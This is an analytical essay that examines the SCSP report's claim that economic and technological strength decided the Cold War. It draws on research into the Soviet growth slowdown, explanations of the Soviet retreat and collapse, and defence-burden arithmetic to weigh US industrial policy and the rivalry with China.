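# Economic strength as the lesson of the Cold War: SCSP's Mid-Decade Challenges report and the US–China technology rivalry

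## Why did the Soviet economy fall behind, and does that support the report's remedies?

In the Soviet Union's command economy, state planners rather than markets decided what factories produced and where investment went. Output grew quickly from the first Five-Year Plan in 1928 until about 1970, apart from the war years, but growth slowed through the 1970s and early 1980s. This slowdown is the main historical support for the base thesis, which holds that a long rivalry between great powers is decided more by each side's economic and technological base than by its armaments. *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), a report by the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposes government support for advanced technology to keep the United States ahead of China. Whether Soviet history favours such support depends on why the Soviet economy slowed, which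 economists dispute.

### Growth and size

Official Soviet statistics overstated growth, so CIA economists built their own national accounts. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, Noren explains that they searched Soviet handbooks, journals and newspapers for data, estimated real growth separately for industry, agriculture, transport and other sectors, and combined the results into a figure for gross national product (GNP). Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, compares the CIA's figures with the official ones and with those of Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist who publicly criticised the official record.

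| Average annual growth, per cent | Official | Khanin | CIA (1990 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 1960–65 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 1965–70 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1970–75 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1975–80 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1980–85 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The CIA lowered its estimate of annual Soviet growth in 1951–55 from 6.8 per cent in 1967 to 5.5 per cent in 1982 and 4.9 per cent in 1990, according to Trachtenberg (2014), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War*. Every version of the estimates shows the slowdown. The CIA also reported it publicly at the time, although Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan and others later accused the agency of missing it. In January 1964 the CIA announced that Soviet growth had dropped below 2.5 per cent in 1962 and 1963, and President Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to Europe to brief the NATO allies.

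Economists agreed much less about the size of the Soviet economy. A 1954 CIA paper, reprinted by Noren in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance*, put Soviet GNP in 1953 at $103 billion, about 29 per cent of the US figure of $350 billion. In 1984 the agency estimated that the ratio had reached 58 per cent in 1975 and then slipped to 55 per cent. Harrison lists estimates of Soviet income per head in the 1980s that range from 12 to 57 per cent of the American level. He relies on a series by the economic historian Angus Maddison, which puts it at 36 per cent in 1973 and 32 per cent in 1989.

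Part of this spread comes from prices. The CIA put Soviet income per head in 1989 at 57 per cent of the American level with both countries' output valued in dollars, and at 34 per cent with both valued in roubles. Each country tends to make more of what is cheap at home, so using one country's prices makes the other's output look relatively larger. Most of the remaining spread comes from judgement. A Soviet refrigerator might be crude and take months to get, and there was no agreed way to discount its value for that. The raw data were also poor, because planners used production figures to set targets and pay bonuses, which gave managers a reason to distort them.

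Moynihan thought the CIA had estimated the Soviet economy at three times its real size. Trachtenberg accepts that the agency may have overestimated it but finds the evidence for so large an error weak, partly because such a small economy could hardly have built the Soviet armed forces. The trend matters more to the base thesis than the exact ratio does, and the independent estimates of the trend are close.

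### More capital, less growth

Growth accounting attributes part of output growth to added labour and capital, and counts the rest as productivity growth. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen 2001) shows that Soviet output growth slowed much more than capital growth. In the 1960s the capital stock grew by 8.0 per cent a year, output by 5.2 and productivity by 1.5. In 1980–85 capital still grew by 6.3 per cent a year, but output grew by only 2.0, and productivity fell by 0.5.

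Abram Bergson of Harvard, the most prominent Western scholar of the Soviet economy, had explained by the early 1970s why planners could not keep capital growing faster than output indefinitely. Capital grows at the rate sY/K − d, where s is the share of output invested, Y is output, K is the capital stock and d is the rate at which capital wears out. If s stays constant while capital grows faster than output, Y/K falls, and capital growth slows until it matches output growth. Planners can postpone that point only by repeatedly raising s, which leaves less output for consumption.

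*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) compared Soviet growth with what a standard cross-country regression predicts from a country's investment and human capital, meaning chiefly schooling. By that measure, Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world, and its relative performance worsened over time. Raw figures in Harrison also suggest that Soviet investment produced little growth. Between 1973 and 1987 the Soviet Union invested 39 per cent of its output and its income per head grew by 1.0 per cent a year, while seven East Asian market economies invested 25 per cent and grew by 5.1 per cent.

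Easterly and Fischer explain the shortfall by a low elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily an economy can use machines in place of workers. Martin Weitzman had proposed the idea in 1970 with this production function:

Y = A[hK^(−p) + (1 − h)L^(−p)]^(−1/p)

L is labour, A is the level of technology, h is a weight on capital, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 + p). Weitzman's estimates for the Soviet Union, h = 0.639 and p = 1.48, give an elasticity of 0.4. Under these estimates, output per worker can never exceed about twice A, however many machines each worker has. At an elasticity of 1, the usual assumption for Western economies, output per worker has no such ceiling.

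The diagnosis depends on the formula. If the elasticity is 1, the data imply that Soviet productivity stopped growing in the 1970s, so something went wrong with technology or management. If it is 0.4, they imply that productivity growth held roughly steady while the country ran out of workers to operate its new machines. The CIA tried a formula of the second type in 1970 and found returns to new investment "strongly diminishing", but Noren reports that the debate over the right formula was inconclusive and that the agency went back to the simpler one.

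The statistics behind the low elasticity are weaker than the finding's fame suggests. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a simple error in Easterly and Fischer's econometrics, and correcting it changed the results substantially. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but said a modified model still produced a low elasticity. Harrison raises a different doubt, that the theory fits the growth series well but implies implausible returns on Soviet capital before Brezhnev.

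### Where the investment went

Allen rejects the low elasticity altogether. In 1950 Soviet output per head was $2,834 and Japan's was $1,873. Both countries then raised investment to more than a third of output, but by 1989 output per head was $17,757 in Japan and $7,078 in the Soviet Union. If accumulating capital were enough to stall growth, Japan should have stalled too. Allen thinks the Soviet data look like diminishing returns only because the state spent so much of the investment money badly.

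His explanation starts with the end of surplus labour. Until about 1970, planners could raise output by building new plants and staffing them with underemployed people from the countryside. Once those people had jobs, growth required closing old plants and moving their workers to better ones. The leadership instead refitted the old plants. In the steel industry, the share of investment spent on refitting and expanding existing works rose from 60 per cent in 1970 to 80 per cent a decade later. Yet studies by the state planning agency showed that new capacity cost 55 per cent more at an old works than on an empty site. Between 1975 and 1985, the industry's capital stock rose by 55 per cent but its output rose by only 10 per cent, and it employed more workers than before.

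The rest went to Siberia. As mines and oil fields in the European part of the country ran down, planners turned to coal, ore and oil farther east, at steeply rising cost, because policy favoured self-sufficiency over imports. Energy's share of industrial investment rose from 28 to 39 per cent in ten years. The coal industry increased its capital stock by 62 per cent but produced only 4 per cent more coal. Saving energy would have been cheaper, but most farms, homes and factories had no meters, and nobody in charge wanted to wait for an industry to be built to make them.

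Allen argues that factory managers carried out their orders, and that the orders "did not make sense". He therefore blames the planners' judgement more than the workers' or managers' incentives, but the two are less distinct than he suggests. In a market economy, a refitted steelworks that produces little extra steel loses money, and its owners or lenders eventually stop funding it. Soviet steelworks received subsidies to cover their losses, so planners' mistakes could continue for fifteen years.

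### Why new technology spread slowly

Joseph Berliner, an American specialist on Soviet industry, gave the standard account of why Soviet enterprises struggled to innovate. Research took place in separate institutes that seldom heard from the factories meant to use the results. Prices gave most of the benefit of a better product to its buyers and little to the enterprise that developed it. Managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and switching to a new process cut output for a while, so a manager who innovated risked his bonus. A manager who did raise output faced a higher target the next year.

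Harrison describes an experiment that shows how hard this was to fix. From 1967 the Shchekino chemical works could cut jobs and share the saved wages among the workers who stayed. Within three years it had cut its workforce by about 15 per cent and more than doubled output per worker. The government then extended the scheme, on paper, to 11,000 enterprises. But ministries kept changing the rules and planners took back the savings, and by the early 1980s the original plant was failing. Elsewhere, managers signed up for the scheme but kept their spare workers by listing them in another category.

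Allen argues against Berliner that these incentives were decades old in 1970 and did not suddenly get worse, so they cannot by themselves explain an abrupt fall in productivity growth. He also points to the cement industry, where engineers experimented on the plant floor and productivity rose. Analyses from the 1960s collected by Trachtenberg offer a partial answer. A planner who wants more steel has a simple goal and a known method, but the same institutions held the economy back more as it grew more complex and ran out of foreign techniques that were easy to copy. Gregory Grossman of Berkeley argued in 1962 that the command principle clashed with a modern economy's need for dispersed initiative.

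Military research made the civilian shortage worse. Military spending rose from 12 per cent of national output in 1966–70 to 16 per cent in 1981–85, according to the CIA estimates that Allen uses. Allen thinks the money alone mattered little, because moving all of the increase into investment would have raised the investment rate only from 36 to 40 per cent. Scientists and engineers were harder to replace. Defence ministries took most of the new technical staff in the decade before 1985, and the number of new civilian inventions put to use each year declined. In the gas industry, for example, one leading factory never managed to build a reliable 25-megawatt pipeline compressor, and the best large Soviet model was a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry. Allen calculates that if lost research explains the whole fall in productivity growth, it accounts for more than half of the slowdown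 in economic growth.

The arms race seems to have aggravated the Soviet slowdown rather than started it. Trachtenberg notes that growth first slowed around 1960, when, by the CIA's estimate, the defence burden was lower than in the fast-growing 1950s. Easterly and Fischer find that defence spending contributed only modestly to the slowdown. The evidence on research staff fits the years after 1970 much better than the earlier slowdown.

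These problems all appeared in computing. Soviet engineers could design good machines, and the BESM-6 of the late 1960s ran about a million operations a second. But rival institutes and ministries produced incompatible models, so a program written for one seldom ran on another, and users had little software. IBM had dealt with the same problem in 1964 by launching System/360, a family of computers that all ran the same programs. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to build a family compatible with System/360, the Unified System, with its East European allies. This gave Soviet users access to a large stock of existing software, but it also meant trailing IBM. By the time the first machines reached customers in the early 1970s, IBM had moved on to System/370.

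Western export controls widened the gap. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), and advanced computers were among the restricted goods. Soviet designers had to work largely from documents and whatever machines they could get. Trachtenberg reports Berliner's view that technology spreads best through people, less well through products and least well through publications, and that the Soviet Union relied most on publications and least on people. CoCom restricted the products, but the Soviet government itself chose to restrict the movement of people and to pay managers in a way that discouraged them from adopting computers.

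CoCom explains little of why the Soviet economy as a whole fell behind. Its controls were in force throughout the fast growth of the 1950s. CIA researchers in that decade searched Soviet industries one by one for weaknesses that might slow growth, and Noren says they found no important ones. The tyre industry, for example, was backward but could probably copy Western equipment. In the 1980s the Soviet Union imported nearly all the large-diameter pipe for its new gas lines. But when the Reagan administration tried to stop the pipeline to Western Europe, CIA analysts gave it an unwelcome assessment of its chances.

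### From the Soviet case to American industrial policy

SCSP supports its remedies with examples from American history, not Soviet failure, so readers who take Soviet decline as an argument for American subsidies are making that inference themselves. It wants a "techno-industrial strategy", meaning government support for advanced sectors that matter to growth and national security. It cites as precedents Alexander Hamilton's 1791 report on manufactures, the subsidised canals and railways of the nineteenth century, the land-grant colleges, the mobilisation for the Second World War and the Cold War programmes that helped start the microelectronics industry.

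The Soviet state invested a larger share of output than almost any market economy and gave science and heavy industry priority for decades, so its history doesn't support the idea that spending more on strategic sectors is enough. It does support one of SCSP's aims, faster diffusion (the spread of a technology from its inventors to the rest of the economy), because Soviet factories never used a good deal of what Soviet institutes invented.

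Opponents of industrial policy can treat the Soviet Union as a warning against any state direction of technology. SCSP acknowledges the general objection and cites a 2021 paper by Scott Lincicome and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, whose subtitle calls government manufacturing plans "ineffective and unnecessary". SCSP replies that in a well-designed strategy, the government sets a demanding technical goal, promises a reward and lets firms compete to reach it, rather than picking winners. Its best example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. Officials chose three vaccine technologies and backed two companies in each, and vaccines reached the public in a record ten months.

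This answers the crudest version of the objection, because Soviet enterprises had no rivals and could not go bankrupt, and a subsidy that preserves both pressures works differently. But SCSP's list contains only successes, and Warp Speed was an unusually easy case, with a single product, a clear test of whether it worked and a government ready to buy every dose. In Allen's history, Soviet planning did well in the 1930s, when the country needed more steel and machinery and everyone knew how to make them, and badly in the 1970s, when the right investments were no longer obvious. SCSP wants the government both to fill known gaps, such as a shortage of domestic chip factories, and to choose which emerging technologies will matter in fifteen years. Allen's history suggests that a government has a fair chance of doing the first and a much poorer chance of doing the second.

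Paul Krugman's 1994 essay "Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession" rejects the idea that countries compete as companies do. Rivals cannot put a country out of business, he argued, and one country's growth usually enlarges the market for another's exports. Living standards depend mainly on productivity at home. The Soviet record supports this, since Soviet growth slowed for domestic reasons and not because American firms took Soviet markets. Krugman's argument applies less to SCSP's concern with military power, which depends on relative resources. John F. Kennedy assumed as much in the 1960 presidential debates when he warned that Soviet output might one day reach 60 or 70 per cent of America's. Krugman's argument still undermines SCSP's practice of describing market share and national security as one contest, because a subsidy that makes sense for defence may not raise incomes.

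The largest recent trial of these ideas is the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Joe Biden signed in August 2022. Within weeks, SCSP welcomed it as a $280 billion package with $52 billion for semiconductor production and research. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which was awarded up to $6.6 billion under the Act, began volume production in Arizona at the end of 2024. In October 2025, TSMC and Nvidia presented the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips made there. It is uncertain how much of this the Act caused, since TSMC had announced the Arizona plant in 2020.

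Intel's case is a bigger problem for SCSP's argument. In August 2025 the company agreed to give the federal government a stake of about 10 per cent in return for $8.9 billion, most of it CHIPS grants that Washington had awarded but not yet paid. Intel competes with TSMC and Samsung, which also received awards, so the programme did begin by funding competing companies. But the government now owns shares in only one of the three, which gives it a financial reason to favour Intel and to keep it in business if its factories fail to win customers.

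## Did economic weakness decide the Cold War?

Economists agree that Soviet growth slowed and that the country fell behind. Many accounts of the Cold War also claim that this decline made Moscow retreat from its rivalry with the United States and that it destroyed the Soviet state. The thesis that economic weakness decided the Cold War depends only on the claim about retreat, because the rivalry ended before the state did. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, announced that he would cut the armed forces by half a million men. He let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989 and accepted a united Germany inside NATO in 1990. The Soviet Union lasted until December 1991.

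### The cost of keeping up

To match a richer rival's military spending, a country has to give up a larger share of its own output. The defence burden it needs is:

own burden = rival's burden × (rival's output ÷ own output)

The United States spent about 5 per cent of its output on defence in 1980 and about 6 per cent by 1986. A country with half that output would have had to spend about 12 per cent to match the 1986 level. The CIA estimated that the Soviet economy peaked relative to the American one in 1970, at 57 per cent of its size, but this figure is disputed.

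| Soviet output as a share of American output | Burden needed to match 5 per cent | Burden needed to match 6 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 57 per cent | 8.8 per cent | 10.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 33 per cent | 15 per cent | 18 per cent |

The Soviet Union spent 15 to 20 per cent of its output on the military in the early 1980s, according to estimates collected by Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*. They describe this as at least four times the American share, though the American figures above imply two and a half to four times. How much military power the money bought depends on the size of the Soviet economy, which is disputed. If Soviet output was half of America's, Moscow was spending the equivalent of 7.5 to 10 per cent of American output, well above what Washington spent, but if it was a third, the two countries'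 spending was roughly equal.

America's allies made it harder for the Soviet Union to match Western defence spending. Suppose that together they produced as much as the United States and spent 3 per cent of their output on defence. Added to America's 6 per cent, this would bring Western spending to 9 per cent of American output. A Soviet economy half the size of America's would have to spend 18 per cent of its output to match that. The Soviet Union's East European allies did little to help.

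Slow growth raised this burden only gradually. If an economy grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its rival, a required burden of 12 per cent rises to about 13.3 per cent after ten years. Most of the Soviet handicap came from having a smaller economy, and it had existed since 1945. But in the 1950s Soviet growth ran about two points ahead of American growth, which would have cut the same 12 per cent to just under 10 in a decade. In its 1961 programme, the party promised to overtake American output per head by 1970. By the early 1980s Soviet leaders could no longer expect growth to reduce the burden.

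### From decline to retreat

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, political scientists at Dartmouth College, make the fullest case that economics drove the Soviet retreat. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one point a year faster than the Soviet one. Britain had faced a similar relative decline between 1893 and 1913, when its economy grew by 56 per cent and Germany's by 90 per cent, and it responded by cutting its commitments and seeking better relations with its rivals. Brooks and Wohlforth think the Soviet Union had less room to manoeuvre than Britain did. Britain's losses went to several powers that also competed with one another, while every Soviet loss benefited the United States or its allies. The Soviet Union was also a challenger with little more than half the leader's output, so it had to keep gaining, whereas a leading power can decline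 for years and still lead.

The CIA estimated that the cost of maintaining the Soviet position abroad more than doubled between 1970 and 1982, and the party's Central Committee put foreign aid alone at 2 per cent of output. The Soviet Union shipped fuel and raw materials to Eastern Europe in return for manufactured goods, many of them too poorly made to sell on the world market. As the most accessible deposits ran out, the fuel and raw materials cost more to extract. In the early 1980s Moscow also made large subsidised loans to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria.

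Brooks and Wohlforth's most original argument is about how Western companies organised production. From the late 1970s they increasingly shared research with competitors, bought parts from subcontractors abroad and invested in one another's countries. New alliances between firms in information technology and biotechnology rose from an average of 6.5 a year in 1970–75 to 271 a year in 1984–87, according to one study. More than 90 per cent of such alliances in the 1980s were within North America, Western Europe and Japan. The Soviet bloc had to make nearly all its own components, including those for computers, electronics and aerospace, on which modern weapons depend. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers, while American factories made almost 8.7 million.

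This helps explain why Gorbachev opened the economy to the West as well as reducing Soviet commitments abroad. Russian governments had traditionally responded to a technological gap by shifting resources from consumers to arms. By the 1980s, that would have required the Soviet Union to duplicate on its own the research that the advanced economies were sharing.

The order of events in Moscow fits this explanation fairly well. Gorbachev at first planned higher military spending for 1986–90, escalated the war in Afghanistan and sent more arms to clients in the Third World. He seems to have assumed that faster growth would pay for all this. Growth did not pick up, and the budget deficit rose from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988. He turned to unilateral cuts only after that. Once he had announced them, the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed publishing the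 real defence burden. Gorbachev refused, because the cuts would have looked absurdly small beside it.

The same sequence also weakens the argument, because Gorbachev's own programme helped produce the deficit and therefore part of the economic pressure he faced in 1988. If he had carried on as Brezhnev did, the Soviet Union would still have had slow growth and a heavy defence burden, but it might have avoided a fiscal crisis for some years.

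### Gorbachev's choices

In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, Robert English (2002) objected that Brooks and Wohlforth left too little room for ideas, especially those of the "new thinkers", the reformers led by Gorbachev. He accepted that economic decline was necessary for reform to begin but thought it far from sufficient. He argued that most Soviet leaders had stopped worrying about their country's relative position by the late 1960s and would have muddled through indefinitely, whereas the new thinkers acted on ideals. In his account, Gorbachev intended radical change from the start and needed political skill to get it past officials who tried to delay arms control.

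Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, replied that they had never called the retreat inevitable. They meant that economic pressure made it the most likely response and left opponents of retreat without a workable alternative. English had some reason to read them otherwise, since according to the journal's summary of Brooks and Wohlforth, ideas "do not explain Soviet retrenchment".

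English offered an alternative, from an interview with General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the General Staff. Gareev said that he and his superior, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, had wanted to abandon Third World clients, stay out of Afghanistan and stop matching American weapons one for one. But Brooks and Wohlforth point out that in the same interview he called for a smaller army, fewer troops in Eastern Europe and an end to building aircraft carriers. These cuts went further than anything Gorbachev did before 1988. Gareev also wanted a crash programme in military technology, although by Gorbachev's account 80 per cent of Soviet spending on science already went to the military.

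Other conservatives faced the same difficulty. Yegor Ligachev, a leading conservative in the Politburo, complained that the economy could not breathe with defence taking 18 per cent of national income, but he did not want to give up the country's military standing. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the coup against Gorbachev in 1991, later said that there had been no alternative to retrenchment. English suspects that Yazov supported the policy to protect his career. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that after his appointment Yazov commissioned a study of Russian military reforms since the sixteenth century, and that the troop cuts after the Crimean War impressed him most.

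Brooks and Wohlforth make the stronger case on whether the Soviet Union needed to cut back. But they use "retrenchment" for both a general's plan to stop building aircraft carriers and Gorbachev's acceptance of a united Germany in NATO. Wide agreement on the first is weak evidence that economics required the second. They also concede that Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, would gladly have kept Eastern Europe if its citizens had not organised against their governments. Economic pressure helps explain why Moscow would no longer spend heavily to keep its allies. Gorbachev still had large forces stationed in the region in 1989, and both his convictions and the economic harm of a break with the West contributed to his decision not to use them.

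### Twenty years of slow growth

Politburo transcripts from 1980 onwards show Soviet leaders worrying about their country's declining power. But in *Ideology and the Cold War* (1999), Mark Kramer argued that none of the three leaders before Gorbachev would have considered Gorbachev's liberalising steps. If so, decline alone may not explain the Soviet retreat, since it also took a new leader.

Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, extends the economic explanation back to the 1960s. Soviet leaders knew the economy was slowing by the end of that decade. In January 1970, as Trachtenberg notes elsewhere, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on Brezhnev's account of the country's economic ills. If Soviet leaders saw the problem that early, their foreign policy should have become more cautious well before Gorbachev, and Trachtenberg thinks it did.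 Brezhnev went ahead with his 1972 summit with Richard Nixon despite the American bombing of Hanoi. He refused to fight for the Arab states in the 1973 war with Israel. In 1975 Moscow advised the Portuguese communists against an all-out bid for power.

Trachtenberg's most striking evidence comes from Poland, where the trade union movement Solidarity was challenging communist rule. On 10 December 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told the Politburo that Soviet troops would stay out "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity". He gave the risk of Western sanctions as one reason, and the rest of the leadership backed the decision not to intervene. Kramer regarded the remark about Solidarity as an anomaly. The Polish government imposed martial law three days later, so nobody knows whether the Politburo would have kept troops out if the communists had lost power.

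The invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 is harder to reconcile with this account. Trachtenberg describes it as a reluctant attempt to avoid losing a client state, and he argues that the Soviet arms build-up of the 1970s was less dramatic than it looked. By the CIA's later estimates, Soviet military spending grew by 2.5 per cent a year in that decade, slightly more slowly than the economy. The gap between Soviet and American spending opened largely because the United States cut back as the Vietnam War wound down. Still, Trachtenberg regards the purpose of the Soviet forces as an open question.

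Trachtenberg's version explains Brezhnev's caution better than it explains the timing of the retreat. By 1988 growth had been slow for more than twenty years, so something else must explain a reversal that took about two. If retreat was the most likely response to slow growth, most Western experts who knew about the slowdown failed to foresee it. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian who had advised President Ronald Reagan, wrote in 1984 that Soviet leaders would always prefer aggression abroad to facing their problems at home. Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Seweryn Bialer of Columbia University also expected decline to make Moscow more dangerous. The diplomat George Kennan was one of the few who thought it would bring moderation.

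### The American build-up

Some of Reagan's admirers argue that his arms build-up decided the Cold War by making the rivalry too expensive for Moscow. His administration did hope to exploit Soviet economic weakness through a "cost-imposing strategy". In May 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, said that Washington must force the Soviet Union to "bear the brunt of its economic shortcomings". Trachtenberg, following the historian Hal Brands, says the aim was to make Moscow accept a reasonable settlement, not to make the Soviet system collapse.

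The arithmetic of defence spending makes the strategy plausible. For each percentage point of GDP the United States added to its defence burden, an economy half its size had to add two points to keep up, and one a third its size had to add three. With Soviet output growing by about 2 per cent a year, three points would absorb eighteen months of growth. Gorbachev used similar reasoning in October 1986, when he told the Politburo that another round of the arms race was "beyond our capabilities, and we will lose it".

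The timing of Soviet decisions fits less well with the argument that Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviet Union to retreat. The Politburo ruled out sending troops to Poland in Reagan's first year, before his build-up could have had much effect. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko held down the growth of military spending even as American spending rose, and Gorbachev then planned to increase it. When he turned to deep cuts in 1988, the American defence budget had been shrinking in real terms for about three years. Reagan's proposed missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, alarmed Soviet leaders, but their scientific advisers thought they could counter it for much less than it would cost to build.

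The US military build-up probably strengthened Gorbachev's case for arms control by making the next round of the arms race look unaffordable. But there is little sign that Moscow bankrupted itself trying to match the build-up.

### The end of the Soviet state

Economic weakness explains the collapse of the Soviet state much less well. The economists Michael Ellman and Vladimir Kontorovich, who gathered testimony from former Soviet officials, concluded that the system performed badly but could have survived for years if its leaders had not undermined it. The Princeton historian Stephen Kotkin described the country as "lethargically stable", a phrase that American Affairs quotes in a review of a book by Vladislav Zubok of the University of London. Zubok argues that Gorbachev's reforms, rather than the problems he was trying to fix, brought the system down.

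The reforms weakened controls that had held the system together. From 1988 managers had more freedom over wages and profits, but the state still fixed most prices and rescued failing enterprises. Wages rose faster than the supply of goods, and shortages worsened. Gorbachev also took the party apparatus out of day-to-day economic management, so nobody had the authority to enforce the plan. Competitive elections then produced leaders in the republics with their own mandates, including Boris Yeltsin in Russia, who withheld revenue from the central government. By 1991 output was falling by 13 per cent a year, a far steeper decline than any in the Brezhnev period.

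Harrison (2002) shows how a command economy can look stable until it suddenly fails. He models it as a game between a dictator and a producer. If the producer expects punishment for slacking, working hard is the better choice, and output can stay high for a long time. But if punishment becomes too burdensome for the dictator and his threats are no longer believable, the producer has no reason to work hard. Harrison finds the Soviet record consistent with a collapse triggered by the miners' strikes of 1989, when the government made concessions.

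Other communist governments survived worse economic conditions. Cuba lost about a third of its output in the early 1990s, after Soviet aid ended, and North Korea went through a famine. Economic decline still helps explain the Soviet collapse, because Gorbachev turned to reform when he concluded that the country could not remain a great power without faster growth. But Brezhnev had faced much the same problem and kept the system intact until his death.

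### Deterrence bought time

A stronger economy takes years to produce a military advantage, and a weaker rival may win before then. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, although Britain, France and their empires together had more resources. Trachtenberg argues similarly that the Soviet Union needed to win quickly, because its richer enemies would have had time to mobilise in a long war. That required strong offensive forces, even if its aims were defensive. He compares its position with Germany's in 1914 and with Israel's for most of its history.

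NATO's forces and American nuclear weapons made it too dangerous for the Soviet Union to attempt a quick victory in Europe. They also protected much of the West's economic advantage. In the earlier example, the allies together produced as much as the United States, and the Soviet Union produced half as much. If Moscow had gained control of all the allies' output, it would have had one and a half times America's output and could have matched an American burden of 6 per cent with one of only 4 per cent. Economic strength therefore mattered so much partly because armaments protected it.

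Brooks and Wohlforth note that Soviet nuclear weapons also gave Moscow a "margin of safety". Gorbachev could withdraw troops and lose allies without much fear of invasion. They add that the weapons didn't cause the retreat, since little about them changed in the 1980s. The base thesis therefore applies to rivals that can deter each other for long enough. In the Cold War this meant more than forty years of deterrence, and governments on both sides had to pay for the weapons throughout.

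## Does the lesson apply to China?

In 2022, SCSP called China an "unprecedented rival", larger and more powerful than the Soviet Union had been, and warned that the United States could not simply repeat its Cold War strategy. Under the base thesis, a rival of that size is a serious problem, because the United States can expect to win only if its base is still stronger.

### The two rivals compared

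Economists compare Chinese and American output either at market exchange rates, which show what China's output would buy abroad, or at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for the lower cost of most goods and services in China. The Chinese figures below come from the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, US trade statistics and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

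| | Soviet Union, 1970s and 1980s | China, 2024 unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of American output | 33 to 57 per cent, depending on the estimate | 64 per cent at market rates, about 130 per cent at purchasing-power prices |
| Income per head as a share of the American level | 32 per cent in 1989 | 32 per cent at purchasing-power prices |
| Share of output invested | 39 per cent | about 40 per cent |
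| Annual productivity growth | −0.5 per cent in 1980–85 | 0.7 per cent in 2009–18 |
| Goods trade with the United States | a few billion dollars a year | $582 billion |
| Defence burden | 15 to 20 per cent | about 1.7 per cent |

Average income in China is about the same fraction of the American level as Soviet income was in 1989. China's economy is larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy was because China has four times as many people as the United States, whereas the Soviet population was about a sixth larger than the American one. China accounts for about 28 per cent of world manufacturing, against about 17 per cent for the United States. SCSP concedes that the United States cannot match this and hopes to offset it with automation and biomanufacturing.

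China looks more like the Soviet Union on productivity. World Bank economists estimated that its productivity growth fell from 2.8 per cent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7 per cent in the decade after, while investment stayed very high. Chinese output at market exchange rates has also slipped from about three-quarters of America's in 2021, mainly because the yuan weakened and Chinese prices stagnated. But Chinese manufacturers, unlike Soviet factories, compete fiercely with one another and sell worldwide, and China's trade surplus passed $1 trillion in 2025.

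SCSP expects China's demographic and economic prospects to worsen after 2030 "unless technology provides an escape ramp", and it fears that Beijing will take more risks before then. Richard Pipes and others wrongly made a similar prediction about Moscow in the 1980s.

Trade gives the United States and China leverage over each other that the Cold War rivals lacked. The Soviet Union never controlled anything that American factories needed as much as they need rare earths processed in China. SCSP put China's share of rare earth processing at about 85 per cent and warned that Beijing might cut off supplies. In 2025 Beijing restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, and Washington agreed to a trade truce that autumn.

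### The defence burden

The United States spent 3.4 per cent of its output on defence in 2024, according to SIPRI. The formula used earlier for the Soviet Union gives the share of output China would have to spend to match US spending, and the share the United States would have to spend to match China if China raised its own share to 5 per cent.

| Rival's output as a share of American output | Burden the rival needs to match America's 3.4 per cent | Burden America needs to match a rival's 5 per cent |
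|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (a Soviet-sized rival) | 6.8 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 64 per cent (China, market rates) | 5.3 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| 130 per cent (China, purchasing-power prices) | 2.6 per cent | 6.5 per cent |

Purchasing-power prices are probably better for valuing soldiers' pay and Chinese-made weapons, and market exchange rates for valuing imports. On either measure, China could match American military spending with a third or less of the Soviet Union's burden. The Pentagon estimates that China's true military budget is 40 to 90 per cent above the published one, but even then its burden would be far below the Soviet level.

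The Reagan administration's cost-imposing strategy would therefore be much less effective against Beijing. For each additional percentage point of GDP that the United States spent on defense, China would have to spend about 1.6 points of its own GDP to match it at market exchange rates, but only about 0.8 points at purchasing-power parity. By the second measure, an arms race would strain the United States more than China. If the larger economy has the advantage in a long rivalry, the United States has lost much or all of the advantage it had over Moscow.

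The United States still has an advantage if its allies are included. Together with the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, it produces roughly three times as much as China at market exchange rates and twice as much at purchasing power parity. SCSP makes a similar argument about a larger group, noting that democracies account for more than 60 per cent of world output. But it also admits that most countries do not want to choose between Washington and Beijing. India, which its figure includes, is one of them. European governments might also stay out of a war in Asia.

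### Historians on the comparison

Odd Arne Westad, a Cold War historian at Yale, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019 that China is a different kind of rival from the Soviet Union. It trades worldwide, its government appeals more to nationalism than to a universal doctrine, and other powers matter more than they did after 1945. In 2024 he compared the rivalry instead to that of Britain and Germany before 1914. Those countries traded heavily with each other while the newer industrial power gained on the older one, but they still went to war. This precedent is awkward for the base thesis because the war came while both economies were strong.

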